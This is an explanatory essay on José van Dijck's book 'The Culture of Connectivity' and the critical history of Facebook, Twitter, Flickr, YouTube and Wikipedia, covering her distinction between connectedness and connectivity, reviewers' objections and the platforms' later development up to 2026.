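# José van Dijck's "The Culture of Connectivity" (2013) and the critical history of social media

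## Social media before 2013 and the difference between connectedness and connectivity

*The Culture of Connectivity: A Critical History of Social Media* is a 2013 book by the Dutch media scholar José van Dijck. It traces the development of Facebook, Twitter, Flickr, YouTube and Wikipedia from their founding to 2012. Van Dijck calls these online services platforms, meaning that their software, rules and business models shape the social activity on them. Most started as places where people kept up with friends or shared what they had made. Within about five years, she argues, most had turned into companies that engineered contact between people and made money from data about it.

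Van Dijck was professor of comparative media studies at the University of Amsterdam when the book came out. She later became the first female president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, and has held a chair at Utrecht University since 2017. She opens the book with a family, the Alvins, to show how far social media had become part of everyday life, and returns to them at the end to look at ways of resisting. In *Jose van Dijck*, a review of the book, Kaun (2014) repeats van Dijck's figure of 1.2 billion people logging on to social media sites in December 2011. The oldest of the sites she studies was then ten years old.

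### The promise of Web 2.0

The World Wide Web dates from 1991, and for its first decade most visitors came to read. "Web 2.0" is a loose name for the services that followed, where anyone could post what came to be called user-generated content. *Engineering Sociality in a Culture of Connectivity*, a chapter-by-chapter review, lists the ones van Dijck starts from: Blogger (1999), Wikipedia (2001), MySpace (2003), Facebook and Flickr (2004), YouTube (2005) and Twitter (2006).

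Hopes for social media peaked around 2006. In *Social media and the culture of connectivity*, a post for her publisher's blog, van Dijck recalled "a remarkable consensus" among internet gurus, activists, bloggers and academics that users would gain more power than they had ever had under mass media. Some even expected ordinary citizens to take the public sphere back from the media conglomerates. That year, *Time* made "you" its Person of the Year, in part "for working for nothing and beating the pros at their own game". In *Person of the Year*, the media writer Douglas Rushkoff found the tribute pandering and wondered why the editors were welcoming people to a place they had reached before the editors did.

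Clay Shirky told a TED audience in 2005 that every new consumer of this media was also a new producer, since the same phone or computer did both jobs. Taken literally, that was never going to be true of most people, but the better version of this optimism does not need it to be. In *Spreadable Media*, Green and Jenkins (2011) take from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler the idea that people watch and listen differently once they know they could contribute, even if they seldom do. Henry Jenkins, the best-known academic champion of "participatory culture", and Joshua Green also make a claim about circulation. Somebody who passes a clip to a friend has judged it worth watching, chosen the friend and the channel, and perhaps added a remark that changes what the clip means. Millions of such judgements, made by viewers rather than broadcasters, decide what a culture pays attention to.

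Green and Jenkins use the example of Susan Boyle, the Scottish amateur who sang on the television show *Britain's Got Talent* in 2009. They grant that the clip came from professional television, but no American broadcaster offered it. Viewers spread it themselves, and within nine days copies on 20 websites had drawn 103 million views. The season finale of *American Idol*, among the most-watched broadcasts in the United States that year, had 32 million viewers.

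### Van Dijck's early doubts

Van Dijck had set out her objections in the 2009 article *Users like you?*, whose title plays on Time's "you". A student's 2012 summary with page references, *Users Like You...May Need to Rethink your Agency*, divides her argument into culture, economics and labour.

On culture, van Dijck denied that active audiences were new. She argued that fans, cover bands and reality television show people engaging with older media, so it is a "historical fallacy" to treat audiences as passive before the web (p. 43). She also noted that few users contributed anything and that the sites steered their visitors, for example with lists of most-viewed videos, which send people towards some videos and away from others. On economics, she described an old three-way relationship between media producers, consumers and advertisers. The optimists had noticed consumers becoming more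 like producers but had paid less attention to advertisers, who could now use records of what each person did online. "Users have no power over data distribution", she wrote (p. 47). On labour, she observed that volunteers supplied the videos, but paid staff at YouTube were taking over more and more of the moderating (p. 52). She thought it a myth that amateurs would gain control over the money their work brought in (p. 54).

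Van Dijck chose YouTube as her test case because Google had just bought it. P2P Foundation's *Theorizing Agency in User-Generated Content* reprints her argument that Google must have been paying for communities of users, because it already owned better video software. Time's explanation of the $1.65 billion price is compatible with hers. It said that advertisers wanted to be where people wasted hours, and that if a tenth of the $54 billion spent on television advertising each year moved to sites like YouTube, its founders would have sold it for too little.

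In a second 2009 article, written with David Nieborg, van Dijck supported the first objection with survey data. The research firm Forrester had surveyed American adults online and classed 52 percent as "inactives" and only 13 percent as "actual creators". Green and Jenkins answered with a 2007 Pew Center survey in which 64 percent of American teenagers online had produced some media. Both figures can be right, since the surveys covered different age groups and Forrester may have required more of a "creator" than having produced something. Green and Jenkins's better reply was that ranking creators at the top dismisses everyone who appraises, criticises and passes things on.

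The two sides agreed, though, on the point that mattered most for the book. Green and Jenkins accept that a site logs every click and view, so even the people whom Forrester called inactive produce data that makes the business more valuable. If so, counting creators settles little. Whether a person shares the Boyle clip with great discernment or clicks on it from boredom, the company owns the record. Jenkins later came close to van Dijck's terms in *Participatory Culture in a Networked Era* (Jenkins, Ito and boyd, 2015), which lists among the core debates of the time whether participation can be meaningful when a corporation controls the conditions.

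### From community sites to data traffic

The book turns these doubts into a history with two periods, which van Dijck dates most plainly in an article of the same year, *'You have one identity'* (2013). According to the article, owners commonly ran their sites as community spaces from 2002 to 2008. After 2008, most corporate owners shifted to making money from "lucrative data traffic between people, things and ideas" (p. 200). Facebook began on college campuses, where an online friend was usually somebody the user had met. It opened to the general public after two years, its membership soared after 2007, and strangers anywhere might now see a user's page. The personal data that had been a by-product of socialising became the resource from which owners made money.

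Finance partly explains the change. *But what happens at the back end?*, another review of the book, describes how venture capital pays for a free service that looks rather like a public utility, and in time the owners want a return. They could sell attention and user data, and according to van Dijck's blog post, YouTube and Facebook gradually altered their interfaces to do so. The sites ranked material by popularity, and sponsored and professional material soon drew far more notice than what amateurs made. The year 2008 is only a rough dividing line, since Google had already paid for YouTube's users in 2006, and Wikipedia, which a non-profit foundation runs, never made this change.

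Van Dijck sorts the sites of the period into four types:

- Social network sites promote contact between people. Her examples are Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn, Google+ and Foursquare.
- Sites for user-generated content support creative work and cultural exchange, by amateurs and professionals alike: YouTube, Flickr, MySpace, Wikipedia.
- Trading and marketing sites sell or exchange goods, as Amazon, eBay, Groupon and Craigslist do.
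- Play and game sites offer games such as FarmVille, CityVille and Angry Birds.

She studies only the first two closely, because social media and the idea of Web 2.0 originated there. The choice suits a history of the broken promise to return the public sphere to citizens, since nobody had made that promise about Amazon. But it gives little attention to the most openly commercial sites, although van Dijck's complaint is that the web had become "a marketplace first and a public forum second" (p. 16). The types also overlap, since people played some of the games inside social network sites. Van Dijck examines the same six aspects of each of her five platforms: technology, users, content, ownership, governance and business model.

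### Two words for what a platform does

Van Dijck uses "connectedness" to mean the ties between people and the social value they find in them. A user who looks up a schoolfriend is seeking connectedness. "Connectivity" refers to the automated links among people, things and ideas that a platform engineers, records and can turn into revenue. Kaun traces this second definition to two passages in the book, which say that platforms engineer and manipulate connections (p. 12) and that these connections quickly became a source of revenue (p. 4). Van Dijck also writes that when companies spoke of "making the Web social", they were in effect "making sociality technical" (p. 12), where sociality means the ways people relate to and deal with one another.

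When someone tells a friend over coffee that she liked a film, the remark is vague and soon forgotten, but on a platform it becomes a click on a button, recorded with a time and an account. Van Dijck calls the results "formalized inscriptions" (pp. 6–7) and notes that casual talk takes on a different value once it exists in this form. In *Ontology*, Couldry and Kallinikos (2017) explain how this works. The platform offers a few narrow channels for action, such as liking, tagging and sharing, and each use produces a discrete unit of data. Software adds up these units, computes which people and things seem to go together, and feeds the results back to users, who then act on what they see.

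The word "sharing" came to cover both connectedness and connectivity. In the older sense, a user shares holiday pictures with friends she chooses. In the newer sense, the company automatically shares information about her with other companies. Van Dijck finds that Facebook succeeded in stretching the norm from the first sense to the second, and she compares this way of talking to Newspeak, the official language in Orwell's *1984*. A "friends only" privacy setting governs the first kind of sharing but does little about the second. The review that reports this defines the whole culture of connectivity as the passing on of information beyond users' privacy settings. That definition is too narrow, because a platform that suggests a new contact also engineers a link, even if no data leaves the company.

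### A friend request as an illustration

Suppose Ana and Ben, who both use a site like the Facebook of 2012, met once at a wedding. A week later the site shows Ana a picture of Ben among people she may know. She remembers him, smiles, and sends a friend request. Ben sees her name and face, looks through some of her pictures, and accepts three days later. As far as they can see, nothing else has happened. They are in touch and both are pleased, which is real connectedness.

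Before Ana clicked, the company's software had suggested Ben to her, perhaps because they had several friends in common. "Friending", van Dijck writes, no longer refers to people you know but to people you "may or should know according to an algorithm's computation" (p. 202). When Ben accepts, the site stores a dated link between their accounts. It can also store things neither of them meant to tell anyone, such as that Ben waited three days and which pictures he looked at. The site has no record of the wedding unless somebody types it in. The link has the same format as the one between Ana and her oldest friend, a blurring that van Dijck remarks on (p. 13).

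The software then draws inferences from this kind of data. Ben and many of his friends follow two cycling clubs, and Ana recently clicked on a picture of a bicycle. Each fact reveals little on its own, but combined with thousands of others, it helps the software group Ana with people who might buy a bicycle and predict that she might like to meet Ben's sister. The site then suggests that Ana connect with her, and if Ana accepts, the software can use the new link to make further inferences.

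A bicycle shop pays the company to show its advertisement to people like Ana. The company seldom sells the friendship itself. Other firms may get data more directly. *Researching social media as if the social mattered* (Couldry and van Dijck, 2015) describes how Uber and Airbnb relied on Facebook to verify their customers, and how Facebook got access to data in return. Ana and Ben pay no money, and they have got what they came for.

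The click that reached Ben also made the record, so Ana could not have done one without the other. That is why van Dijck refuses to study what users see apart from what the company does with it. Kaun observes that the platforms in the book involve both connectedness and connectivity and that the line between them is increasingly blurred. The distinction still holds, because each can exist without the other. Ana could have written Ben a letter, which would have connected them without feeding any algorithm, and the site computes links between people who never take up its suggestions.

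### What the word "social" leaves out

Van Dijck prefers the term "connective media" to "social media", which describes what Ana and Ben were doing but not what the company was doing. She and Nick Couldry later called the choice of the word "social" "one of the smartest semantic moves in the history of media institutions". In 2010 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, vowed to make everything social. Couldry and van Dijck think he meant moving social life onto a network where his company could trace it, calculate with it and profit from it.

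The comparison with Newspeak suggests that much of this is deliberate. Couldry and Kallinikos, who build on van Dijck, are more cautious. They attribute the blurring of old friends and new contacts to the way databases work, since a database can hold only what fits its categories, and they expressly rule out mischief. Both accounts can be true. A programmer needs one format for all friendships regardless of what anyone wants to conceal, while intent can explain the words a chief executive chooses when about to sell shares.

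Van Dijck treats users as active participants rather than dupes. In her article on Facebook and LinkedIn, she notes that people had learned to use the buttons to their own advantage, collecting followers to promote themselves. This makes the records harder to interpret, because Ana's list of friends now contains people she loves, people the software suggested and perhaps some she added to look popular, all in the same format. Near the end of the book, van Dijck writes that it is "easier to encode sociality into algorithms" than to work back from the algorithms to what people were doing (p. 172).

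## How the book studies Facebook, Twitter, Flickr, YouTube and Wikipedia

Van Dijck combined two theories so that she could study users' behavior, the software and the business behind it together. Actor-network theory explains how people and software affect each other. Political economy, which studies how ownership, markets and law distribute power, explains the company's goals.

### Two theories

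The French sociologist Bruno Latour is the best-known advocate of actor-network theory, which counts even objects as "actors" if they affect what happens. A speed bump is an actor because it slows cars down, much as a police officer would, even though it has no intentions. The box of suggested friends on Ana's screen is also an actor, since she would not have written to Ben without it. Ana affects the software in turn, because it can use her response to one suggestion to compute the next.

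The review *But what happens at the back end?* quotes van Dijck's description of a platform as "a set of relations that constantly need to be performed" (p. 26). On this view, a platform is never a finished object, and Facebook would cease to exist if everybody stopped posting, even if its servers kept running.

Van Dijck had already tried a related idea on Twitter in *Tracing Twitter* (2011), which covers 2006 to 2010. The article uses the concept of "interpretive flexibility", which the blog inkdroid (2016) traces to a 1984 paper by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. A new technology often goes through a period when people disagree about what it is for. Twitter's early users chatted on it, passed on news, organised groups and sold things. *Interpreting the Development of Twitter* (Bruns, 2010) reports that when van Dijck presented this work in Hong Kong, she named technology, social practices,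 content and business models as the four factors she thought were shaping the site, and remarked that operators and users did not have equal power.

An owner can change a setting for everybody overnight, while a user can change it only for herself, and tracing how the four factors affect one another does not explain that inequality. According to *But what happens at the back end?*, van Dijck found actor-network theory weak on the wider economy and turned to the Spanish sociologist Manuel Castells, who treats information networks as powerful industrial players. His approach focuses on institutions: who owns a site, who finances it and what the law lets its owner do.

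Political economy has the opposite weakness. It can explain why Facebook needed advertising revenue, but it explains little about why a thumbs-up button was a good way to get it, or why people enjoyed pressing the button. Van Dijck concedes that the two theories may not be an ideal match, according to a review titled *The Culture of Connectivity* in the online journal *Kairos*. She also combined them in her 2013 article *Facebook and the engineering of connectivity*.

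### Six elements

The book takes each platform apart into six elements. The first three treat it as a product of technology and culture:

- Technology is the software and hardware that carry people's activity and steer it.
- Users and usage covers what people do with the site, including their protests and the ways they get round its restrictions.
- Content is what people post, along with the form the site gives it.

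The other three treat the platform as an economic and legal structure:

- Ownership concerns who controls the company and how it deals with other companies.
- Governance means the rules on conduct, privacy and property, most of them in the terms of service, and the way the company enforces them.
- The business model is how the site makes money.

Ownership and governance are missing from the list Bruns wrote down in 2010, and they are where political economy enters most plainly.

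Van Dijck divides technology further, into five concepts. She draws here on software studies, a field that examines computer code as part of culture.

- Data are what a user supplies, such as a photograph. Metadata describe the data: when and where she took the photograph, and whom she tagged in it.
- An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a result from data, such as the order in which posts appear.
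- A protocol is a set of rules for how people or machines may interact. On Facebook a friendship needs the consent of both people, while on Twitter anyone can normally follow a stranger without asking.
- An interface is the point of contact with the software. Users see buttons and menus. Other companies' programs connect through interfaces that users never see.
- A default is a setting that applies unless the user changes it.

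### Facebook through all six elements

In 2010 Zuckerberg said that Facebook was building a web where "the default is social". Van Dijck quotes the phrase (p. 45), and the *Kairos* review introduces her Facebook chapter with it. Under such a default, users share their information unless they find the setting and opt out. In her article on Facebook and LinkedIn, van Dijck argues that the overwhelming majority of users lacked the interest or the skill to set their privacy controls as they wished. The study she cites tested tools for limiting targeted advertising across the web, so it supports her claim only indirectly, but it is hard to dispute that most people leave defaults alone.

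Facebook introduced the Like button on its own pages in 2009 and offered it to other websites in 2010. Suppose Ana clicks Like on a film review on a newspaper's site. The newspaper's page loads the button from Facebook, and her click raises the count beside it by one and sends Facebook a record linking her account to the review. Facebook may then show her friends that she liked the review, and some of them will open it and click Like too, creating more records.

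Gerlitz and Helmond (2013) call this system the "Like economy" and emphasise that the button instantly turns what people do into comparable data. Whether Ana loved the film or just wanted to be kind to a critic she knows, Facebook gets one Like, which it can add to others and rank. The button also changed how websites connect. An author makes an ordinary hyperlink by hand, whereas a Like creates a connection that runs through Facebook. Gerlitz and Helmond add that much of this happens in the back end and by default. Because the button loads from Facebook's servers, the company could register that a logged-in user had opened the page even if she never clicked the button.

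The clearest case of Facebook reshaping content is Timeline, which Zuckerberg presented in September 2011 as "the story of your life". Until then, a profile had worked rather like a database that each person could use in her own way, as a private archive or as a place to be seen. Timeline, which was compulsory, arranged everything a user had ever uploaded by date, with the most recent month at the top. It prompted her for a baby picture at the bottom and, further up, for school classes, a wedding and a first child. Facebook had existed only since 2004, so most people had to find the earlier pictures themselves. Van Dijck points out that the format drew more information out of people and made it uniform, so that algorithms could detect patterns in it more easily.

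Timeline also affected who might see old posts. Van Dijck says that switching to it made all of a user's earlier posts public, even those restricted to friends, and that users had seven days to make changes. Her argument would hold even if the privacy settings had stayed the same, because Timeline made old posts easier to find. A photo of a drunken party in 2007 is fairly safe when nobody will scroll back that far, but much less safe once visitors can jump straight to that year.

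Van Dijck cites a 2011 survey of 300 hiring professionals by the firm Reppler, in which 91 percent said they screened candidates through social network sites. More of them looked at Facebook (76 percent), where people were less guarded, than at LinkedIn (48 percent), where people presented themselves professionally. Almost 70 percent had rejected a candidate because of what they found.

In 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites. After users protested in a public campaign, the company apologised and made the feature optional, and it closed Beacon in 2009. The *Kairos* review reports further apologies between 2009 and 2012, after Facebook opened user information to outside companies. Van Dijck concludes that for every three steps Facebook advanced, protest made it retreat only one (p. 54, quoted in *But what happens at the back end?*).

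LinkedIn did much the same in August 2011. It had used members' names and pictures in advertisements for companies they followed, without telling them. After complaints, it replaced the names with phrases such as "three people in your network" but kept using the members as recommenders. Protest won a concession in each case, but it seldom made people leave. In a February 2012 poll that van Dijck cites, more than half of Facebook's subscribers said they worried about their data after Timeline was introduced, but she expected few of them to close their accounts.

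On governance, the *Kairos* review counts more than five layers of terms of service on Facebook, all hard to navigate. One rule required people to use their real names. Zuckerberg defended the idea behind it by saying that having two identities showed "a lack of integrity". Van Dijck counters with the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1959 argument that everyone performs differently for different audiences. For example, a teacher who restores vintage cars at weekends is not deceiving her pupils by not mentioning it in class. The rule was also commercially useful, since advertisers pay more readily for accurate information about one person than for fragments that seem to describe three.

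Facebook's business model centered on advertising. In a Sponsored Story, a business paid to have a user's post about it appear among her friends' news, where it looked like any other post. Facebook claimed that this was three to ten times as effective as an ordinary advertisement. Alongside Timeline, the company released a tool that let advertisers track their results in real time and adjust their ads. Van Dijck describes the model as a "contentious balancing act between stimulating users' activity and exploiting it" (p. 64). Facebook has to exploit that activity enough to make money, but if it goes too far, people stop supplying the data.

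Facebook's ownership changed in May 2012, when it sold shares to the public. The company already had to satisfy users and advertisers, and according to the *Kairos* review, it now had to satisfy stockholders as well. They could not dictate decisions, because Zuckerberg kept a majority of the votes. But a listed company has to publish its revenue every quarter, and a disappointing figure can lower the share price.

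### How one change leads to another

Facebook's Timeline shows how the elements affect one another. A company about to sell shares needs growing revenue, which it can get from better-targeted advertising. Uniform data make targeting easier, so designers standardise the interface. The new interface changes what people post and leads some of them to complain. The company may then add a privacy setting or rewrite a paragraph of its terms. Those changes limit what advertisers can do, which gives the company a reason to look for another format.

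The first step in this argument is the weakest, because van Dijck's article relies on the interface, executives' public statements and press reports, which do not show what Facebook's managers said to each other in 2011. The timing fits a company preparing to list on the stock market, but Facebook could also have introduced Timeline because its designers thought people would like it. The later steps are easier to check, because anyone could see the new format, the complaints and the advertisements.

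Changes spread between companies too. Van Dijck treats each platform as a "microsystem" within a larger ecosystem of connective media, and writes that "every tweak in a platform sends ripples down the entire ecosystem" (p. 26). LinkedIn added a news feed partly because Facebook's had succeeded, and later enlarged its pictures after Facebook did, so the two sites came to look more alike despite their different owners and purposes.

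### Twitter, Flickr and YouTube

Twitter's founders presented it as a neutral channel. In 2009 Jack Dorsey hoped that people would use it as they used the telephone or email. Telephone companies do not rank calls by interest, but Twitter ranked topics in a list of trends and displayed each person's follower count, so some users reached far more people than others. Bruns noted in 2010 that 10 percent of users were writing 90 percent of the tweets, and that the site had changed its prompt from what users were doing to what was happening. Newspapers began to print tweets as ready-made quotations, relying on the platform to vouch for the speaker, according to a passage from the book on inkdroid (pp. 76–77). The *Kairos* review continues the account to 2012. By 2011 chief executive Dick Costolo was calling Twitter an "information network". That year the company took over TweetDeck, a popular program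 for managing tweets, and made plain that it meant to earn money from the flow. Van Dijck sees a paradox in a site that people took for a natural meeting place while its mechanisms "promote engineering and manipulation" (p. 82). In 2012 Twitter also announced that it would block tweets country by country where local law required it. Van Dijck takes this as a sign that the company was seeking new markets, although its earlier practice of blocking a tweet everywhere had hidden it from more people.

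Flickr began in 2004 as a community of people who cared about photographs and discussed them. According to the *Kairos* review, its members wanted the owners to invest in connectedness and "were willing to pay for the privilege" (p. 94). Yahoo bought the site in 2005 and tied it into its other services. It took more interest in the pictures' tags and locations, which it could use to show skiing advertisements to people who uploaded pictures of skiing. Flickr's managers later tried to serve both sides. They kept paid "pro" accounts and opened The Commons for pictures from public archives, but they also made an agreement with the picture agency Getty Images. Van Dijck calls their position a "contentious double bind" (p. 108), and by 2012 many members had gone elsewhere. In *Flickr and the culture of connectivity* (2011) she had also questioned the idea that the site's pictures add up to a collective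 memory. Software can group pictures that a thousand strangers have labelled "Berlin" without those strangers having remembered anything together.

YouTube's founders offered an alternative to television in 2005, in which anyone with a camera could broadcast videos as well as watch them. Van Dijck compares the site's years up to 2007 to a rebellious adolescence, which ended when Google, the owner since 2006, stopped fighting the media companies over copyright and went into business with them. By 2012 the site used software to find unauthorised copies, gave professional producers their own space, and shared advertising money with people who had popular channels. The *Kairos* page on the site, *YouTube*, gives her figures for how few people contributed their own videos. The company claimed 800 million monthly visitors in early 2012, but about 4 percent of users supplied 75 percent of the content.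 A 2011 study found that 63 percent of the most popular uploaders were posting material copied from others. The partnership with television therefore displaced fewer home-made videos than the site's early slogans would suggest. Van Dijck objects to Google's language, because the company kept invoking the ideal of participation to justify the commercial use of connectivity (p. 130).

### Wikipedia and the business model as a cause

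Van Dijck's chapter on Wikipedia, the only nonprofit site of the five, is titled "Wikipedia and the neutrality principle". Anyone may edit an article, but contributors must present published views fairly and in proportion, and must be able to cite sources for what they write. In *Wisdom of the Crowd or Technicity of Content?* (2010), Sabine Niederer and van Dijck objected that the debate over whether amateurs could write a reliable encyclopedia considered only human contributors. Bots, programs that edit automatically, were reversing vandalism, repairing links and adding routine facts. Editors also had different levels of permission, and a bot could rank above an ordinary registered user but below an administrator. Wikipedia's openness is in tension with the rules, ranks and software that keep it usable.

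Wikipedia was not run for profit, yet it shared several features that van Dijck describes on Facebook. It turned people's contributions into standard records, relied on automation, and gave some users far more influence than others. The pursuit of profit therefore cannot fully explain these features, which a site with very many contributors may need whoever pays for it. Unlike Facebook, Wikipedia had no advertising and no financial reason to keep loosening its defaults so that people would reveal more about themselves. It also left the history of every article open to any reader, while Facebook kept most of its records to itself. The business model therefore explains what a platform does with its records better than it explains why the records exist.

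One nonprofit is weak evidence, and an encyclopedia differs from a social network in more than how it is funded. People use Wikipedia to look up subjects such as the Thirty Years' War, and advertisers could learn less about them from that than from their wedding pictures. Flickr is a useful second case because it turned towards advertising data after Yahoo bought it, even though its members were paying subscriptions. Those subscriptions could support a community, but Yahoo was not obliged to keep relying on them.

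## What critics said and what later happened to the five platforms

Most reviewers recommended the book and objected more to its organisation and vocabulary than to its facts. A deeper disagreement emerged in 2014, when van Dijck and eight other scholars argued in print about how far platforms steer their users. The later history of the five platforms is relevant to both the reviews and the 2014 debate.

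### One platform per chapter

Kaun thought social media changed so fast that van Dijck's choice of platforms might be out of date within a year. She would have preferred each chapter to follow one feature of connective culture across all the sites. A chapter on defaults, for instance, could have compared how Facebook, Twitter and Flickr set theirs. She found the stories of individual companies helpful but felt the larger story "remains in the background".

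The Chilean sociologist Matías Valderrama Barragán (2018) reviewed the Spanish translation, *La cultura de la conectividad*, five years after the book first came out, when Kaun's prediction should already have come true. He complained of countless case studies of single networks that soon go out of date, but made an exception for van Dijck's book because it compares networks. A history of Facebook up to 2012 also stays true however much Facebook changes afterwards. Chapters on single platforms can follow a chain of causes inside one company, such as the one that led to Timeline. A chapter on defaults would have had to break up that chain. Kaun's second complaint is harder to answer, since anyone who wants to know how connectivity in general grew between 2006 and 2012 has to piece it together from five separate accounts.

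Valderrama Barragán objected that the book follows the "big fish" and neglects both their smaller competitors and the global South. Users in Latin America live under foreign terms of service and laws that few of them understand. In van Dijck's defence, a few companies, most of them American, wrote those terms and set the defaults, so a book about how platforms came to work as they do has good reason to focus on them. But it cannot explain what people in Santiago or Lima did with the Like button, and Valderrama Barragán rightly points to anthropologists such as Daniel Miller for that kind of research.

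### Two theories and a slippery term

In a review for *Kairos*, Casey McArdle wrote that joining actor-network theory to political economy "complicates her critique more than aids in its structured analysis" and that newcomers might get lost. But McArdle praised the six headings that van Dijck uses in every platform chapter. Those headings apply the two theories, so a reader who finds them useful has already accepted most of the combination. Valderrama Barragán thought the combination worked, and noted that critics commonly fault political economy on its own for treating users as passive.

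McArdle's other complaint was that van Dijck at times loses track of what her key term, connectivity, means. The reviews are evidence for this, since three of them used the term in different senses. Kaun kept to van Dijck's own definition, while *But what happens at the back end?*, which appeared in the journal *Information Research*, used the narrower one about privacy settings. McArdle wrote that online there are "no boundaries", "only connectivity", which is close to the everyday sense in which everything on the internet links to everything else.

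The *Information Research* review nevertheless called the book a milestone, and perhaps a model for later work. Its reviewer was tired of research on selling things through social media and wanted more on understanding social media. The review contrasts a platform's front end, where friends meet, with its back end, where the company works on the records. This contrast is easier to remember than van Dijck's "connectedness" and "connectivity", but it leaves out how the back end changes what people see through suggestions and rankings.

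### How far platforms steer people

Clark, Couldry and colleagues (2014) discussed this question in a written exchange in *Participations*. Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar then at Cornell University, began with a change Facebook had made to its ranking early that year. The change seemed to favour news sites over Upworthy, which specialised in stories with highly clickable headlines. Facebook might have distorted what its users had chosen to share, or it might have corrected a distortion that Upworthy had caused. Upworthy's traffic might also have dropped for some other reason.

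Van Dijck replied that she had designed her six-part model for such entanglements, but that "even with the most refined instruments" it was very difficult to grasp how a platform steers people, mainly because users and scholars see only a small part of how it works. Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp caused an outcry, but hardly anyone objected when it announced partnerships with four of the most influential data companies, which she thought might matter as much. She admitted some nostalgia for newspaper and television editors, whose decisions had at least been visible. Her acknowledgment that so much is hidden is a large concession, because an analyst who cannot see the algorithms or the data deals has to infer much of what the model covers under technology, ownership and business model.

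Gillespie doubted that secrecy was new, since newspaper readers had never seen how editors picked the news either. He was struck more by the scale of the patterns algorithms work on, which even a platform's operators have trouble perceiving. Alison Powell of the London School of Economics thought outsiders could learn a good deal by experiment, for example by checking which phrases Google completes and which it blocks. Such tests can reveal that a rule exists, but they are less useful for finding out how the rule affects a billion people.

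Gillespie then questioned the premise. He wrote that platforms, though easy to imagine as puppet masters, might be more like "reeds trying to stand up in a howling wind tunnel". More than a billion people were using Facebook for countless purposes, and he found the company's attempts to impose a structure pitiable next to that force. He admitted that this view went against his own habits of thought, and he wanted researchers to keep both pictures in mind.

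Nick Couldry answered that those who hold platform power resemble environmental designers, who cannot control an exceptional storm but can channel ordinary winds most of the time. This comparison fits van Dijck's evidence better than either of Gillespie's images. A default setting doesn't force anyone to use it, and users can protest against it, but it changes what most people do on an ordinary day. Couldry's comparison could also be tested by changing the design for some users, leaving it alone for others, and comparing the two groups. In 2014 the companies could run such experiments, but their critics couldn't.

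Henry Jenkins asked what people thought they were participating in. YouTube speaks of a "YouTube community", but people who follow a television series think of themselves as fans of the series, and they have moved from mimeographed newsletters to photocopies to one website after another. His team had interviewed more than 200 young activists, and almost every group they belonged to worked across several platforms. These groups saw Facebook as one tool among many, rather like the telephone. Gillespie agreed in part, but pointed out that Reddit's users become keenly aware of being Reddit users when the site changes its voting algorithm.

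Jenkins's point strengthens Kaun's objection, because a chapter about one site does not follow people after they leave it. But people can lose something when they move, and Abigail De Kosnik gives an example. While the dialogue was in progress, NBCUniversal announced that it was closing Television Without Pity, a site where fans had discussed programmes for years. The fans planned to regroup elsewhere but could not take the archive with them. After complaints, the company agreed to keep it online, but Christopher Kelty was unimpressed: "we serve at the pleasure of the sovereign".

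### Twitter, Flickr, YouTube and Wikipedia since 2012

Twitter came under one person's control in October 2022, when Elon Musk bought it for $44 billion and took it off the stock market. The following July he renamed it X and said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Van Dijck was right to make ownership one of her six elements, but in the book owners matter mainly because they want a return. A very rich private owner can pursue other aims and absorb the losses, at least for a while. In 2024 X began using people's posts by default to train Grok, the AI model of Musk's company xAI, and in 2025 xAI bought X. Many users had left for Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads, as Jenkins would have expected, but they had to find their followers again there.

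Flickr, by contrast, moved away from advertising. SmugMug, a family-owned business that sells photo hosting to subscribers, bought it in 2018. SmugMug ended Yahoo's offer of a terabyte of free storage, limited free accounts to 1,000 pictures, and argued that giving storage away had made the site serve advertisers. It had an interest in saying so, because it wanted people to pay. Still, this is about as good a test of van Dijck's claim about business models as there is likely to be. Once the owner no longer depended on advertising, the site turned back towards the photographers who had been willing to pay for it.

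Van Dijck titled her YouTube chapter "the intimate connection between television and video sharing". By May 2026, YouTube had the largest share of American television viewing of any media distributor, at 13.8 percent of watch-time, according to Nielsen's *Streaming Hits 48.6% of Total TV Usage in May* (2026). PPC Land's *YouTube gains 0.4 points to 13.8% of US TV* reports that Disney came second with 10.0 percent. YouTube began as an alternative to television, and its lead goes further than the partnership van Dijck described. The shares combine amateur and studio videos, so they can't settle her complaint about amateurs.

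Wikipedia still has a nonprofit owner and carries no advertising, but it has lost readers to companies that use its articles. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent from the same months of 2024. It blamed young people's preference for video, and AI systems and search engines that answer questions directly, often from Wikipedia's own text. Fewer visitors may mean fewer volunteers and donors. In January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that pay for fast, reliable access to its content. This fits van Dijck's idea of an ecosystem well, but her contrast between Wikipedia and the commercial sites needs a small change. Wikipedia now earns money from large technology companies, although it sells them access to articles, not data about its readers.

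### The end of the Like button on other websites

Facebook's Like button, which had spread across the web from 2010, disappeared from other companies' sites on 10 February 2026. Le and Lin (2025) had announced the end of the Like and Comment buttons three months earlier in *Platform Evolution*, on the developer blog of Meta (the name of Facebook's parent company since 2021). They wrote that the buttons "reflect an earlier era of web development" and that their use had declined. On sites that kept the old code, the Like button would shrink to an invisible element of zero by zero pixels. People could still click Like within Facebook itself.

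The trade site Social Media Today commented that users no longer need to "Like" things. Anne Helmond, who coined the term "Like economy" with Carolin Gerlitz, reads the change similarly. In *The Platformization of Everything* (2026), she uses it to illustrate a shift from the early social web to platforms that centre on AI, and argues that platforms keep changing how they expand into other areas of life. Meta still tracks what people do elsewhere, although the button that visitors could see and choose to press is gone. For example, shops install the Meta Pixel, code that reports visits and purchases, to measure their advertisements.

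### Friends' posts and the Meta trial

Much of what van Dijck could not see in 2014 came out in an antitrust case. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, had accused Meta of keeping a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta won in November 2025, after a trial of more than six weeks. The opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), quotes extensively from Meta's internal documents.

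Some later developments closely match the book's account. Van Dijck had described Facebook as balancing two aims, stimulating users' activity and exploiting it. Meta now strikes that balance separately for each person. It tracks whether advertisements make someone use the app less, and shows more of them to people who will tolerate more. Van Dijck had also expected few worried users to leave. In 2018 it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and opinion of the company fell further than ever before. But a Meta study found that such opinions had no significant and consistent effect on how much people posted or on advertising revenue.

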